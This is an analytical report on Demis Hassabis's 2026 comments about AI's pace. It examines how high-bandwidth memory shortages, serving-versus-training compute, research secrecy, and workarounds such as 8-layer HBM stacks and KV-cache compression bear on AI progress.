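# Hassabis on memory shortages, research secrecy and the pace of AI

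## What Hassabis said in January 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher. He was a chess prodigy and designed video games before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

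In January 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave an interview to Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, before leaving for the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, published on 21 January, Albergotti (2026) reported that the AI industry was running into limits on how fast it could accelerate, in particular a shortage of memory chips and a retreat from open research. He quoted Hassabis as suggesting that a slower pace might be welcome.

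The article is short, and its most striking ideas are Albergotti's rather than Hassabis's. Semafor puts its writers' opinions under a separate heading (here, "Reed's view"), but some of Albergotti's interpretation also appears in the news paragraphs at the top. Readers have to separate his views from Hassabis's before they can agree or disagree with Hassabis.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over its operations. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". The handover may have begun much earlier. The Decoder relayed a Semafor report that Hassabis had stepped back from daily operations about a year before, and a DeepMind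 engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that reporting lines had been moving away from him for a while. If so, Hassabis still had the title and an overview of the unit when he spoke to Albergotti in January, but he may no longer have been deciding each week who got which chips.

### Memory chips and compute

Much of the interview is about compute, the amount of calculation available for building or running AI. Companies use it mainly to build models, which is called training, and to run finished models for users, which is called serving or inference. In training, a computer runs through very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well. For years training took most of the compute. As Semafor explained in *Google DeepMind CEO on the AI tricks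 up the company's sleeve*, by January 2025 serving had come to need more compute than it used to, partly because a model can perform far better when it does more calculation before answering.

Hassabis told Albergotti that AI had entered an era of "full commercialization", and that "you've also got to balance serving with training", since chips answering customers' questions aren't available to train new models. Google's cloud business rents out the company's AI processors, called TPUs, and The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* described Google's own researchers queueing for what was left. The Decoder, citing CNBC, added that the customers include Anthropic, a competitor. Part of the shortage inside Google DeepMind therefore comes from Google's decision to rent out chips it could have kept for its own researchers, so only some of the delay those researchers face is evidence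 about the world's supply of components.

Albergotti listed semiconductors, memory and energy as the resources that data center builders were competing for. Hassabis then said, "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow." Albergotti meant high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside an AI processor to feed it data very quickly. Its bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, is about 15 times that of ordinary memory modules per channel, according to lecture slides from Stanford.

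In March 2026 Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer of OpenAI, described the same bottleneck to a Washington audience. "Right now, it's memory", he said, adding that in the past it had been power, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026). The agreement between two competitors is decent evidence that memory was scarce, though neither executive put a figure on how much the shortage was holding AI back.

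The second half of Hassabis's sentence also limits what one can conclude from the first half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the year's supply of memory allows the industry to add 100 units of compute, and that the supply of electricity would allow 110. Unlimited free memory would then raise the amount added by only 10 percent, because electricity would become the constraint. If the bottleneck moves as readily as Hassabis suggested, the delay that memory alone causes is only the gap between the memory limit and the next one. Hassabis did not estimate the size of that gap.

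A month later he returned to the subject in an interview with CNBC, calling the memory shortage a potential "choke point". According to Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage is creating an AI 'choke point'* (2026), he said that the "whole supply chain" for memory was under strain and that physical limits were "constraining a lot of deployment", with more demand for Gemini than Google could meet. This claim is about serving customers. A company loses revenue when it turns them away, but its research may continue as before.

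Hassabis also made a claim about research that bears more directly on the speed of progress. He told CNBC that a laboratory needs many chips "to experiment on new ideas at a big enough scale" to see whether they will work, according to India Today's *Google DeepMind chief says AI development could soon reach a choke point* (2026). He said that designing its own processors gives Google only partial protection, because everything still comes down to "a few suppliers of a few key components". That description fits ordinary memory, at least, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control nearly 92 percent of the market for DRAM, the chips stacked to make HBM, according to USC's *DRAM Deficit*.

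Hassabis made the research argument most fully in April 2026, when he spoke to Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC. When Stebbings asked about the biggest bottlenecks, Hassabis replied, "I think compute is the big one," in the transcript on Versolexis, and gave two reasons. The first, a familiar one, is that larger models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The second is that "the cloud is our workbench". Researchers have to test a new method at a reasonable size, because a method that works in a small experiment often fails in the main system. An organisation with many researchers and many ideas therefore needs a great deal of compute before it trains any product.

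This is a better argument than the simple one that fewer chips mean smaller models, because it explains how a hardware shortage could also reduce the supply of ideas. But in April Hassabis was talking about compute in general, and memory is only one part of that. He is also a buyer of chips, so he could be expected to want more of them.

### Secrecy

Hassabis told Albergotti he remembered a time when only a few dozen people worked seriously on AI and most of them were good friends. Large companies employed many of them and still let them do open research, which meant publishing methods and results that anyone, including competitors, could use. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of Google this way, as did AlphaFold.

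This kind of sharing affects the pace of AI through algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If a laboratory finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, its existing chips can do twice as much. Everyone else can make the same gain if the laboratory publishes the method; otherwise, competitors must discover it themselves, hire someone who knows it, or do without.

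Hassabis is quoted only briefly on research secrecy. He said there is "so much commercial pressure" that companies can no longer share some things quite as openly, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He could not credibly have objected more strongly, because DeepMind had by then tightened its own rules on publication. In the quoted remarks he expresses regret about secrecy but does not say that it slows AI down.

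That statement comes from Albergotti, who wrote near the top of the article that a pullback in open research had "constrained AI's ability to scale quickly", and further down that private research slows the "cross-pollination of ideas". In his opinion section, he attributed the same view to Hassabis. He reported that people at leading AI companies usually tell him secrecy makes no difference to progress, because staff change employers so quickly that "the research might as well be published". He found it telling that Hassabis "thinks otherwise", but acknowledged that Hassabis "didn't quantify the effect".

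Albergotti conducted the interview and may well have heard more than he quoted. Semafor also released a 17-minute video of the conversation, but *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis & The Paradox of AI Progress* (Kim, 2026) summarizes it by repeating the article's opening paragraphs, which does not show whether Hassabis said more. It seems fair to treat "secrecy slows AI" as a view that a careful reporter attributed to Hassabis, though his published words do not go that far.

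In June 2026 Albergotti interviewed Hassabis again, on stage at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, and asked whether DeepMind still had the people to win. Hassabis acknowledged "a lot of talent movement between all the leading labs", according to the transcript of *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). The sceptics in Albergotti's article rely on the same fact, but Hassabis was discussing recruitment and did not address what the departing researchers take with them.

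In April he had told Stebbings that the open-source community usually takes about six months to work out the leading companies' ideas and build its own versions. On that estimate, secrecy delays the spread of an idea only by months. Yet in the same conversation he predicted that laboratories able to invent new methods would gain "a bigger advantage over the next few years", because the existing ideas were nearly exhausted. The two remarks are compatible if competitors cannot copy each invention at once and the leaders keep inventing faster than the others catch up. They suggest that Hassabis thinks secrecy mainly affects who is ahead, since a secret can add a lot to one company's lead with little effect on the pace of the whole field.

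### "Not as fast"

Hassabis said of the pace of AI, "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast." His reason was that society has a lot to think through, from commercial questions to philosophical ones, and little time to do it before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

The statement that AI was not improving as fast leaves out the comparison. It could mean that AI was improving more slowly in January 2026 than a year or two before, or more slowly than it would have with plentiful chips and open publication. The second reading is compatible with very fast improvement, and Hassabis's other statements favour it. That same month, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about earlier fears that progress was tailing off. In the exchange, which CMSWire published, Hassabis answered that his team had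 "always been seeing great improvements" and had found the question puzzling.

By April he was a little more guarded. He told Stebbings that early generations of language models had brought enormous jumps, perhaps "almost like doubling in performance" each time, and that this had to slow at some point. He said the returns from adding compute were still "very substantial, although they're a bit less than they were" at the start. The slowing he described was in the gain from each round of expansion, and smaller gains can still add up to rapid progress if the rounds come quickly or each one is bigger. He also said that most areas of AI were ahead of where he had expected, and he stood by his forecast of a very good chance of AGI within five years.

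Albergotti went further than Hassabis, writing that shortages and secrecy "might provide natural guardrails" for AI. The "paradox" in his title is also his own idea. He suggested that the commercial success of current AI might delay whatever comes after it, because companies now use their chips to serve customers and keep their discoveries to themselves. He added that such a delay "might not be so bad", since rapid change could be destabilizing. Hassabis may agree with all of this, but his remarks on record are milder and include no proposal to slow anything down on purpose.

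Hassabis gave Stebbings a fuller account of why time matters. He expected AGI to bring ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution, in a decade instead of a century. He worried about bad actors misusing AI and about keeping more autonomous systems within their guardrails. He wanted international minimum standards, with government institutes to test models against them, and thought it unfortunate that the need had arisen when countries were cooperating so poorly. Extra time would help with that only if governments and companies used it, and a shortage of memory chips does not make them use it.

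### The claims to test

The first two claims below concern effective compute, which researchers often define as compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a company's compute doubles in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Scarce memory would mainly affect the amount of compute, and secrecy the efficiency of the methods. Hassabis's point about the workbench links the two, because a laboratory short of chips runs fewer experiments and so finds fewer improvements.

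- **Scarce memory slows AI.** Hassabis said that memory was the current bottleneck and that a shortage of chips holds back both deployment and experiments. Proof that memory is scarce and expensive would not be enough to establish the claim, because companies might find ways to do more with the memory they have.
- **Secrecy slows AI.** Albergotti wrote this and ascribed it to Hassabis, against the usual opinion of the laboratory staff he speaks to. Companies plainly publish less than they did. Whether the field moves more slowly as a result depends on how fast unpublished ideas travel by other routes.
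- **A slower pace is welcome.** Hassabis said only that it "may be", and gave the need for time to prepare as his reason. Here measurements of chips and models can settle only part of the question, since the rest depends on what people would do with the time and on what they would lose by waiting for the benefits.

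## The case that scarce memory limits AI growth

### Why a language model needs fast memory

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To produce each token, the processor multiplies the numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters. A large model's parameters take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, but most AI processors can hold at most a few hundred megabytes on the processor itself. The parameters are therefore stored in the HBM next to the processor, and the processor has to read them again for every token.

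Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. This reduces how much data is read from memory, but the memory still has to hold the whole model because the next token may need different parameters.

The processor also has to read the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation. "KV" stands for key and value, two lists of numbers that the model computes for every token in each of its layers. When the model adds a token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones to identify the relevant tokens, then uses their values. Without the cache, the processor would have to recompute every key and value in the conversation for each new token.

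The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. Take a model with 80 layers, in which every layer has 8 sets of keys and values (engineers call them key-value heads), every key or value consists of 128 numbers, and every number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 megabytes. The 2 at the front is there because each token has both a key and a value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes about 33 gigabytes.

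If this model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes of a chip with 192 gigabytes of HBM, the remaining 122 gigabytes can hold three such conversations, which take 99 gigabytes in total, but not a fourth. A chip with half as much memory would have 26 gigabytes left after loading the model, which is too little for even one conversation.

Bandwidth matters as much as capacity. If the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, it needs about 9 milliseconds to read the model's 70 billion parameters once, at one byte each. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, so a processor that performs 2 quadrillion operations a second finishes the arithmetic in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed at which the model generates text, while doubling the processor's calculating power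 would barely change it.

Companies reduce the waste by serving several users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. With a single long conversation, the chip reads 103 gigabytes per token and produces about 78 tokens a second. With three, it reads 169 gigabytes to produce one token for each user, so each user waits longer, but the total rises to about 142 tokens a second. Serving more conversations at once lowers the cost of each token, but memory limits how many the chip can hold.

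Bandwidth is less of a problem in training than in serving, because the computer works through many thousands of tokens at a time and so does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it reads. Capacity is more of a problem, because the memory has to hold the corrections the computer is making to the parameters as well as the parameters themselves. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or six of the 192-gigabyte chips, before loading any data. Much recent training also has the model write long answers and rewards the good ones, and writing those answers needs memory in the same way as serving does.

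### Making HBM

HBM starts as DRAM. The manufacturer prints memory circuits on a silicon wafer and runs thousands of vertical connections through each chip before cutting the wafer up. It then bonds eight, twelve or more chips on top of one another, with a control chip at the bottom. These connections let the stack deliver data along many more paths than a memory module on a circuit board can. Another company, usually TSMC of Taiwan, then mounts several stacks and a processor side by side to make one unit. This is advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

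Making a gigabyte of HBM takes much more factory capacity than making a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from December 2025, Micron put the ratio at three to one against DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, and warned that it rises with each generation. By June 2026, Micron was putting the ratio at more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

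Some of the extra capacity is needed because the vertical connections and their supporting circuits leave less of each chip for storing data, and some because stacks fail. If, hypothetically, each of twelve bonding steps worked 99 percent of the time, only about 89 percent of the stacks would work, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. The next generations will be even harder to make. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to need larger chips with more layers of metal wiring, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site inews24.

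A manufacturer that switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore makes less memory in total. At a ratio of three to one, wafers that would have yielded 30 million gigabytes for phones and computers yield 10 million for AI. The boom in data centers has raised the price of game consoles in this way. Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the shortage had cut into electronics manufacturers' profits and made price rises hard to avoid. As long as AI companies outbid phone makers, manufacturers can keep switching wafers to HBM, and its supply can grow much faster than the supply of memory as a whole.

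Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate HBM because it is made of DRAM, which they also dominate. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so prices collapse when the industry builds too many factories, and the weaker firms fail. Qimonda of Germany failed in 2009. Elpida of Japan failed in 2012, and Micron then bought it. A newcomer would need leading DRAM technology, the skill to stack DRAM chips, and a lot of money. SK Hynix alone planned to spend at least 40 trillion won, about $30 billion, on capacity in 2026, according to Ganglani.

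Even with enough money, companies cannot increase the supply of memory quickly. A memory factory needs a cleanroom, a very large space with almost no dust in the air, and then machines that only a few suppliers make. In MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026), Cantor analyst C.J. Muse put the wait for equipment at one to two years. Micron said in December 2025 that it would break ground on its first New York factory early in 2026 and that the factory would supply memory from 2030. According to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), Micron's first new factory in Idaho should produce wafers from the middle of 2027, and a second Idaho factory and an expansion in Japan should follow in the second half of 2028.

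Samsung made the same point about the whole industry in October 2026. It expects companies to invest much more in 2027 but doubts that this will relieve the shortage in 2028, because they must first construct buildings and install machines. Manufacturers can get more out of existing factories by moving to finer circuits. Micron is doing so, but still forecasts that the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by only a little over 20 percent in each of 2027 and 2028.

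### How much memory AI chips used

The research group Epoch AI examined which components limited AI chip production in 2025, comparing HBM, advanced packaging and advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and over 90 percent of its advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concluded that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks.

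Companies don't publish most of these quantities, so Epoch AI estimated them. It derived the number of chips from financial filings and analysts' reports, adjusted for inventory held by Nvidia and AMD, and used each chip's specifications to calculate how many wafers and packages and how much HBM they required. It estimated the supply of logic dies from TSMC's revenue, packaging from trade estimates of monthly capacity, and HBM from Micron's figures for the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It shifted the dates because a logic die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reported the middle result. The chip counts are a weak point because they were inferred from revenue.

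Even if the percentages are right, they do not show that memory in particular was short. AI chips are the main use of HBM, so their designers would buy most of it even when it was plentiful. The 12 percent figure for logic dies is AI's share of a supply that also goes into phones and laptops, so the fair comparison is with AI's share of all DRAM wafers. Logic dies are unlikely to have been the limit, because the 12 percent figure shows that there were plenty of advanced ones AI companies could have bid for. Packaging is as good a candidate as memory on this evidence. Showing that memory was short would require data on prices and unfilled orders.

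Epoch AI also estimated what each component of an AI chip costs, multiplied that by the number of chips the same four companies produced, and calculated each component's share of the total cost. The brackets show the range if all component costs are as unfavorable or as favorable as Epoch AI thinks plausible.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
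| Logic dies | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The rise for HBM from 52 to 63 percent is probably real, but it is not certain because the ranges for the two figures overlap. If only the cost of HBM varies, the ranges are 48 to 56 percent at the start and 60 to 67 percent at the end, which do not overlap.

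Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that increase, rising from about $12 billion to $32 billion a year. Some of the increase came from putting more memory in each chip. Nvidia's H200, for instance, has 76 percent more than the H100 it replaced. A company that puts more memory in its product will spend more on memory whether or not there is a shortage, so these figures show how much AI chips depend on HBM but not how scarce it was.

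Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had meanwhile grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year, to between 68 and 75 million terabytes a second. It calculated this by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth, for the same four companies and Huawei. The total is equivalent to about nine million chips with the 8 terabytes a second used in the example above.

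Nvidia reports combined sales of the H100 and H200, so Epoch AI had to estimate the mix from other evidence, such as trade reports on when H200 deliveries began. Epoch AI got the range of 4.0 to 4.5 by varying its assumptions about which version of each chip customers bought, and the true uncertainty may be wider. The figures also count chips when they ship, and some may have waited months for a data center. The estimate of fourfold growth could be off for these reasons, but growth is unlikely to have been slow.

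### Growing fast and still short

The supply of memory can grow fourfold in a year and still fall short of what buyers want at the current price. Suppose AI companies wanted 100 units last year and got all of them. This year they want 800, but manufacturers deliver 400. Half the orders go unfilled, even though the companies get four times as much new memory as before. We can infer from the shortage that companies would have expanded faster with more memory, but not that they expanded slowly.

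In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but Nvidia would have had trouble doubling its sales if it could not get memory.

Memory makers report that they are falling further behind demand. When SK Hynix published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, it told analysts that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). It expects the shortage to last through 2030.

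"Sold out" overstates how much of its memory SK Hynix has firmly committed. The company has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, which Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, described as major cloud companies. These agreements cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company counts itself as sold out by adding purchases that customers are still discussing. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, also reported that the company plans to keep the capacity outside those agreements free so that it can respond to the market, which it could not do if all of it had firm buyers.

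The claim that customers want twice the supply also needs care, because buyers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order double. They may also place the same order with more than one manufacturer. Buyers drop these extra orders when supply improves. Deposits make over-ordering more expensive, but SK Hynix takes them only on the agreements it has signed.

SK Hynix also has an obvious interest in people believing that memory will be short until 2030. That belief encourages customers to sign long contracts at today's prices and investors to hold on to their shares. The company's share price had fallen by just over half from its mid-year peak, Ganglani reported, as investors worried that AI spending would slow. The shares rose 10.9 percent on the day of the results.

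SK Hynix's building plans also suggest some doubt. The company is hurrying to put up the shells of its new factories, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and bring in machines as demand requires, according to 권 and 박. This is a sensible way to avoid another glut, but it also means that the supply of memory in 2029 depends partly on how much SK Hynix decides to make, and the company earns more when memory is scarce. Its executives argue that new factories add less than people think because HBM takes up so much capacity.

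Samsung reported its results a day later. According to 권, it had sold all of its HBM for 2027 at the prices it wanted, and customers were still asking for more. Ten large customers had signed long-term contracts and another ten were negotiating. According to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), the company forecast that demand from AI would far exceed the industry's supply in 2027, and expected supply to remain tight in 2028. Micron had published its results at the end of September. It had agreed terms for the vast majority of its HBM for 2027, Evertiq reported, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had no "line of sight" to a time when supply would match demand.

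The three sellers share the same interest, so their statements don't independently confirm one another. Their financial accounts are more convincing because they record what customers have already paid. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 56.8 percent in the quarter it reported in December 2025. Three quarters later it was 87 percent, which means customers were paying $100 for memory that had cost $13 to make. In that last quarter, Micron's DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage, while the amount it shipped rose by only a mid-single-digit percentage. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit. When prices rise that far above costs and output hardly increases, buyers want more memory than the factories can make, regardless of what the executives say about 2030.

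Customers are also committing money years ahead, which suggests they expect memory to stay scarce. Micron has signed 26 agreements under which the customer pays whether or not it takes the memory, and these customers have pledged $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits.

The buyers have given few details. Hassabis and OpenAI's Brad Lightcap both named memory as the bottleneck early in 2026. Nvidia's actions also suggest a shortage, though not specifically of memory. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments had reached $390 billion and that rising costs had led it to revise its pricing. Nvidia has also made agreements to expand production with two manufacturers of substrates, the small boards on which finished chips sit, so it evidently thinks that more than one component could hold it back.

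### From shortage to slower research

A memory shortage slows AI research only if four conditions hold. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must reduce the supply of AI chips, and this must leave the companies that build models with less computing power. They must then cut research as well as service to customers. Finally, the research they cut must be work that would have led to progress.

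There is good evidence that the memory shortage reduces the number of AI chips produced. A processor designed for a certain number of HBM stacks can't ship without them, so once stocks run out, each missing stack holds up a chip. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, SK Hynix told analysts that its customers were trying to build more AI processors from a limited amount of HBM, and that some were asking for shorter stacks to do so. They would have little reason to do this if something other than HBM were limiting their production.

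It is much less clear how many chips the world has lost this way, because that depends on the next limit. SK Hynix's forecasts make memory look like the tightest one. 董 reported that the company expects large cloud companies to raise their investment by more than 60 percent in 2027 and their secured electrical power to more than double, while the DRAM market grows by about 25 percent. This comparison somewhat understates how fast HBM supply can grow, since HBM can take capacity away from phones and computers and so grow faster than DRAM as a whole. The forecasts also come from a company that sells memory. Ganglani, in contrast, described continuing bottlenecks in data center construction, and chips made with additional HBM would sit unused if the buildings for them weren't ready.

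Unlike missing stacks, higher prices mainly affect who gets the memory, and do little in the short run to change how much there is. The richest AI companies can pay, so the available chips will tend to go to them, and smaller companies and universities will go without. A shortage could so leave the frontier labs almost unharmed while slowing everyone else. Epoch AI's figures cover chip designers and don't show which labs used the chips.

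A modest memory shortage can cut research sharply if a company puts its customers first. For example, a company might expect to have 150 units of compute next year and plan to use 80 for serving customers and 70 for research. Because memory is scarce, it gets only 120 units, which is 20 percent less. If it has promised its customers the full 80, research falls from 70 to 40, a loss of 43 percent.

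That example assumes that customers come first. The Next Web's account of queues at Google suggests that research there does run short of chips, though partly because Google rents chips to outsiders. A company has a reason to serve customers first, because their money pays for its next chips. But if it neglects research, it will have a worse model to sell next year, and it can instead raise its prices or limit heavy users. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divided their chips month by month during the shortage to tell whether the 43 percent in the example is too high or too low.

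The last step, from fewer chips to fewer discoveries, rests mostly on Hassabis's argument that researchers must test ideas at a large scale before they can trust them. The argument is plausible, and it suggests that a shortage would mainly limit big experiments. A laboratory with 40 units of compute instead of 70 can still run nearly all of its small tests, but it may be able to try only one of two promising methods at full size. It will presumably drop the one it thinks less likely to work, so losing 43 percent of its compute should reduce its progress by less than 43 percent. How much less depends on how well researchers can predict which ideas will succeed, and they often can't predict this if small tests mislead as often as Hassabis suggested.

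## The case that developers can work around scarce memory

A company that can't buy enough memory can try to use less. Chip designers can put less memory beside each processor, and programmers can change how models use it. If they succeed, the shortage will make AI more expensive but won't slow its progress much.

### Shorter stacks

Some of SK Hynix's customers want HBM stacks with 8 layers of DRAM instead of 12, as 권 reported in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (2026). Twenty-four DRAM chips make two stacks of 12 layers or three stacks of 8. If each processor still gets the same number of stacks, customers can build 50 percent more processors from the same DRAM.

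Each processor then has a third less memory but about the same bandwidth, because a stack's bandwidth depends on the connections at its base, not its height. The chip in the earlier example had 192 gigabytes, which held a 70-gigabyte model and three long conversations. With shorter stacks it has 128 gigabytes, enough for the model and one conversation. Three of these chips serve three conversations, while two of the original chips, built from the same amount of DRAM, served six. The buyer pays for an extra processor but serves fewer people, because a third copy of the model takes up memory.

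Companies can avoid most of this loss by linking the chips and dividing one copy of the model among them, as they must do anyway with a model too big for one chip. Either set then has 384 gigabytes in total and room for nine conversations, but the three smaller chips together read memory 50 percent faster than the two larger ones. Sending data between chips offsets some of that gain. Training can benefit too, since nine of the smaller chips have as much memory as six of the larger ones and 50 percent more processing power.

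Shorter stacks cost more per gigabyte because 8 layers, rather than 12, share the cost of the control chip. 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* that the research firm TrendForce puts the difference at 10 to 20 percent. But shorter stacks fail less often. At the hypothetical 99 percent success rate per bonding step, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks would work, against 89 percent of 12-layer ones. 董 reported that SK Hynix told analysts that each DRAM chip in its next generation of memory, HBM4E, holds more data, which makes up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers.

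SK Hynix did not name the customers. Nvidia is probably one, though the public evidence is mostly about tests and requests to suppliers. In August, Liu and Liu reported in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of its next processor, Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than planned, according to three people with direct knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* gave the capacities as 192 and 256 gigabytes, compared with the announced terabyte.

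The comparison with a terabyte may exaggerate the cut, because Nvidia announced the terabyte figure for a unit with four processor chiplets and 16 stacks. The lower test figure is exactly two thirds of the current Rubin chip's 288 gigabytes, which is what replacing 12 layers with 8 would give. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) confirmed in early August that Nvidia was comparing several designs, and added that the company had not chosen one.

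Later that month Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make 8-layer stacks a larger share of the memory they supply for Vera Rubin, the generation now reaching data centers. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) listed heat and packaging failures among the reasons, along with supply, so the shortage may not explain the whole change. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was also moving Rubin Ultra toward 8-layer stacks.

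Nvidia's specifications don't yet show shorter stacks. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), a thin but specific source, reported in November that the Rubin datasheet still listed 288 gigabytes of memory, but that the bandwidth had dropped from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second. A lower speed requirement presumably lets manufacturers sell stacks that would otherwise have failed inspection, which would also stretch the supply. Rubin Ultra is not due until the second half of 2027, so shorter stacks can't have let Nvidia build many more processors so far.

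### Smaller caches

Programmers can act sooner, and the KV cache is an obvious place to save memory because it took up 99 of the 169 gigabytes in use in the earlier example. That cache stored each number in 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 values. Using three bits instead would save memory, but the computer would have to round every number to one of only eight values. Simple rounding works badly because a few numbers in each list tend to be much larger than the rest. If the eight values are far enough apart to cover the large numbers, most of the small ones are rounded to the same value.

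*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a method developed mainly at Google, deals with this by rotating each list before rounding it. The rotation mixes the numbers together but preserves the relationships between lists that the model relies on. It also spreads out the large values, so the numbers follow a known bell-shaped curve whatever the conversation is about. Programmers can therefore calculate the best rounding levels once, in advance, and use them with an existing model. Rounding still distorts the comparisons between tokens, so a second version uses one bit per number to correct this.

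They tested the method on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model averaged 50.06 points both with the full cache and with 3.5 bits per number, which uses 78 percent less memory. At 2.5 bits, which uses 84 percent less, the average fell to 49.44. Summarization scores fell most, from 26.55 to 24.80. An older method, KIVI, scored 50.16 at 5 bits, slightly better than no compression, so differences of a tenth of a point probably mean nothing. In another test, the model had to find a sentence hidden in a document of up to 104,000 tokens, and it did as well with a cache a quarter of the size as with the full one.

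That result fits the worked example closely. At a quarter of the size, each conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 8 gigabytes instead of 33, so the 122 gigabytes left beside the model hold 14 conversations instead of three. The chip reads about 185 gigabytes to produce one token for each user, so it produces around 600 tokens a second in total, up from 142. Each user waits only slightly longer for each token. A company would have needed five chips to hold those 14 conversations, and now needs one.

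Smaller caches also make shorter stacks more attractive. The table compares two chips with 12-layer stacks to three chips with 8-layer stacks. Both setups have the same total memory, and every chip holds a full copy of the model.

| Cache size | Two chips, 12 layers | Three chips, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 conversations, 285 tokens a second | 3 conversations, 233 tokens a second |
| One quarter | 28 conversations, 1,213 tokens a second | 21 conversations, 1,319 tokens a second |

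The shorter stacks reduce output by 18 percent with full caches but raise it by 9 percent with small ones. The company has to buy and power a third processor to get that increase, though.

The savings are smaller for short conversations. A chat of 1,000 tokens takes only 0.33 gigabytes, so the original chip already has room for about 370 of them. Producing one token for each chat takes about 26 milliseconds of arithmetic and 24 milliseconds of reading memory. The processor is therefore the limit, and a smaller cache would make room for more chats without increasing the total number of tokens the chip can produce per second.

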